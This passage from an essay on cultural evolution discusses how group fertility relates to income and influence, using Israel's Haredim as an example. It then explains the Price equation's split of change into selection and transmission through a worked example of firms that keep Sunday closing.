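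Defenders of memes have replied that close resemblance is enough, however it comes about, or that some ideas are copied even if others are not. Another reply gives up replicators altogether. In a model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, individuals learn badly but tend to adopt whatever most people around them do, so their errors largely cancel out and common practices stay common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few researchers in the field now rely on cultural replicators. The objection therefore seriously weakens memes as a general theory of culture, but it does much less to weaken Dawkins's narrower point that the number of people who hold a value and the number of children they have are different quantities.

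### Leading in births, trailing in income

A group's lead on one measure of fitness does not justify a forecast that it will win on another. The Haredim of Israel, one of Hanson's examples of a fertile group, are far ahead if fitness means children but far behind if it means income. They have 6.5 children per woman and make up about 14.3% of the population, as Israel National News reported from a 2025 statistical yearbook. In 2022, however, the average Haredi worker earned 55% as much as the average non-Haredi Jewish worker, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, which publishes the yearbook.

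Tercatin, in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*, reports a population projection. Forecasting the Haredim's share of the country's income would require separate evidence about income. If a group is 14.3% of a population and each member receives 55% as much as everyone else, the group has about 8% of all income. If it grows to a quarter of the population and the income gap stays the same, its share rises to about 15%. But if its members' relative income falls to 30% in the meantime, its share is only about 9%, hardly more than before.

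That evidence is mixed. According to the Institute's report, the gap between Haredim and other Jews had grown in most areas of life over the previous twenty years. A different report, also covered by Israel National News, found that Haredi households' net income from work rose by 57% between 2014 and 2022, against 46% for other Jewish households. Both could be true, since a household's income can rise when a second adult takes a job, even if no worker's pay catches up.

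The relevant measure of fitness depends on the contest. A large poor group has more votes than a small rich one, so births predict election results fairly directly once the children grow up. They are a less direct guide to who wins a bidding war for land, because wealth matters there.

In small-scale societies, wealthier people often have more children. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* cites many studies that found this pattern, but also many that found no link or the opposite one, especially where people depend on markets. For example, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that among Chilean women past childbearing age, those of higher social position had had fewer children. Evidence that successful foragers have more descendants therefore cannot support a forecast about a modern city.

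Even reproduction can be measured in more than one way. A mother of ten may have fewer grandchildren than a mother of six if fewer of her children survive and marry. For this reason, *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used Finnish parish registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to follow families over three generations. Galton and Fisher were forecasting over centuries, so their arguments depend on the number of descendants several generations later.

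### Selection and transmission in one equation

Once a writer has chosen a measure of fitness, the Price equation shows how much of a change in a population came from selection. The American scientist George Price published it in 1970. The change in a trait's average equals the part due to some members leaving more successors than others, plus the part due to successors differing from the members they came from.

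*The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates this with three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. A shopper handles them all, which lowers each apple's quality by 0.05 through bruising, and buys the best one, now at 0.85. Her choice raised the average by 0.4 and the bruising lowered it by 0.05, for a total change of 0.35.

In symbols, the equation is

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

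z is the trait, and w is fitness, the number of successors a member leaves. A bar marks an average, so Δz̄ is the change in the population's average trait, while Δz is the difference between one member's trait and its successors' average. Cov(w, z), the selection term, is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if members with more of the trait leave more successors. E is the average over all the original members, and the last term is the transmission term.

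To represent a value, let z be 1 for a firm that keeps a standard, such as closing on Sundays, and 0 for a firm that does not. The average of z is the share of firms that keep the standard. Suppose that 50 of 100 firms keep it. Their fitness, the average number of successors each firm has after a few years, is 0.9, and the fitness of the others is 1.1. The firms that kept the standard therefore have 45 successors, and the others have 55. Nine of those 45 then give up the standard, so 36 of the 100 firms still keep it.

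Average fitness is 1, so the left-hand side is simply the change in the share. The two terms on the right are

Cov(w, z) = (0.5 × 0.9) − (1 × 0.5) = −0.05

E(w × Δz) = 0.5 × 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.09

The share falls by 14 percentage points, from 50% to 36%. Five points come from replacement, because keepers lost ground to other firms, and nine come from compulsion, if competition made the nine firms give in. The equation cannot be used to test that condition, because the transmission term would be the same if their owners had simply lost their faith.

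No one can infer the cause from the fall in the share of keepers, because the share falls from 50% to 36% in every row of this table.

| Keepers' fitness | Others' fitness | Surviving keepers who give it up | Points from selection | Points from transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 20% | −5 | −9 |
| 0.72 | 1.28 | None | −14 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 28% | 0 | −14 |
| 1.10 | 0.90 | About 35% | +5 | −19 |

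In the last row, the standard declines even though it is good for business. Nettle found the same thing when he simulated a thousand singers over twenty generations, each learning from five singers in the generation before. In one version, singers with complicated songs attracted more pupils, but the pupils forgot the surprising parts, so songs became simpler even though selection favoured complexity. On a graph, the result looked almost identical to a version in which selection favoured simple songs.

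Researchers can sometimes measure the two terms separately. Nettle cites an experiment by Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas, who recorded which stories people chose to read and how people changed stories when retelling them. Both processes favoured disgusting content. For the firms, an investigator would need records of which ones closed, grew, or changed their opening hours.

Even with such records, the split can mislead, because a small selection term doesn't prove that competition is mild. If all 50 keepers see bankruptcy coming and open on Sundays just in time to avoid it, and all 100 firms do equally well afterwards, the selection term is zero. The transmission term then accounts for the whole loss of 50 points, even though the threat of replacement caused all of it.

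The result also depends on which trait z measures. A devout baker who starts opening on Sundays but still thinks it wrong counts as a loss if z measures conduct, but as no change if z measures belief. The choice of fitness measure matters too, as before. If bakers who keep Sunday closing go out of business more often but the survivors grow, their share of firms could fall while their share of sales holds steady.

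The equation also describes only the past period. If the firms' rates stayed the same for another period, the share of keepers would fall from 36% to about 25%, but the equation doesn't imply that the rates will stay the same. Customers might start to prefer firms that close on Sundays, or the law might change.

Finally, it must be possible to tell whose successor is whose. This is fairly easy for firms and children but much harder for convictions. Nettle describes two researchers who send a theory back and forth, each changing the other's mind, so neither is the source or the successor. People often arrive at their moral and political views the same way, by arguing with friends whose own views are changing. In such a group, nobody's successors can be counted, so the two terms of the equation have no definite values.
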